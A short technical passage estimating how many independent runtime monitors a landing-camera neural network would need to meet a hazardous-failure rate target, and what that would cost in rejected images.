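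The choice between architecture and network depends largely on how many dangerous errors the monitor can catch. Suppose a failure is hazardous, so the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but testing supports only 10⁻⁵ per hour for the network. The monitor and fallback would then have to remove 99% of the risk. On ordinary test images, the three landing-camera monitors of Dario and colleagues together missed about half of the network's errors, so even with a perfect fallback they would only halve the risk. Reaching 99% would take about seven such sets of monitors with independent misses. The tested set also rejected 41% of all images. If rejections were independent too, seven such sets would reject more than 97%.
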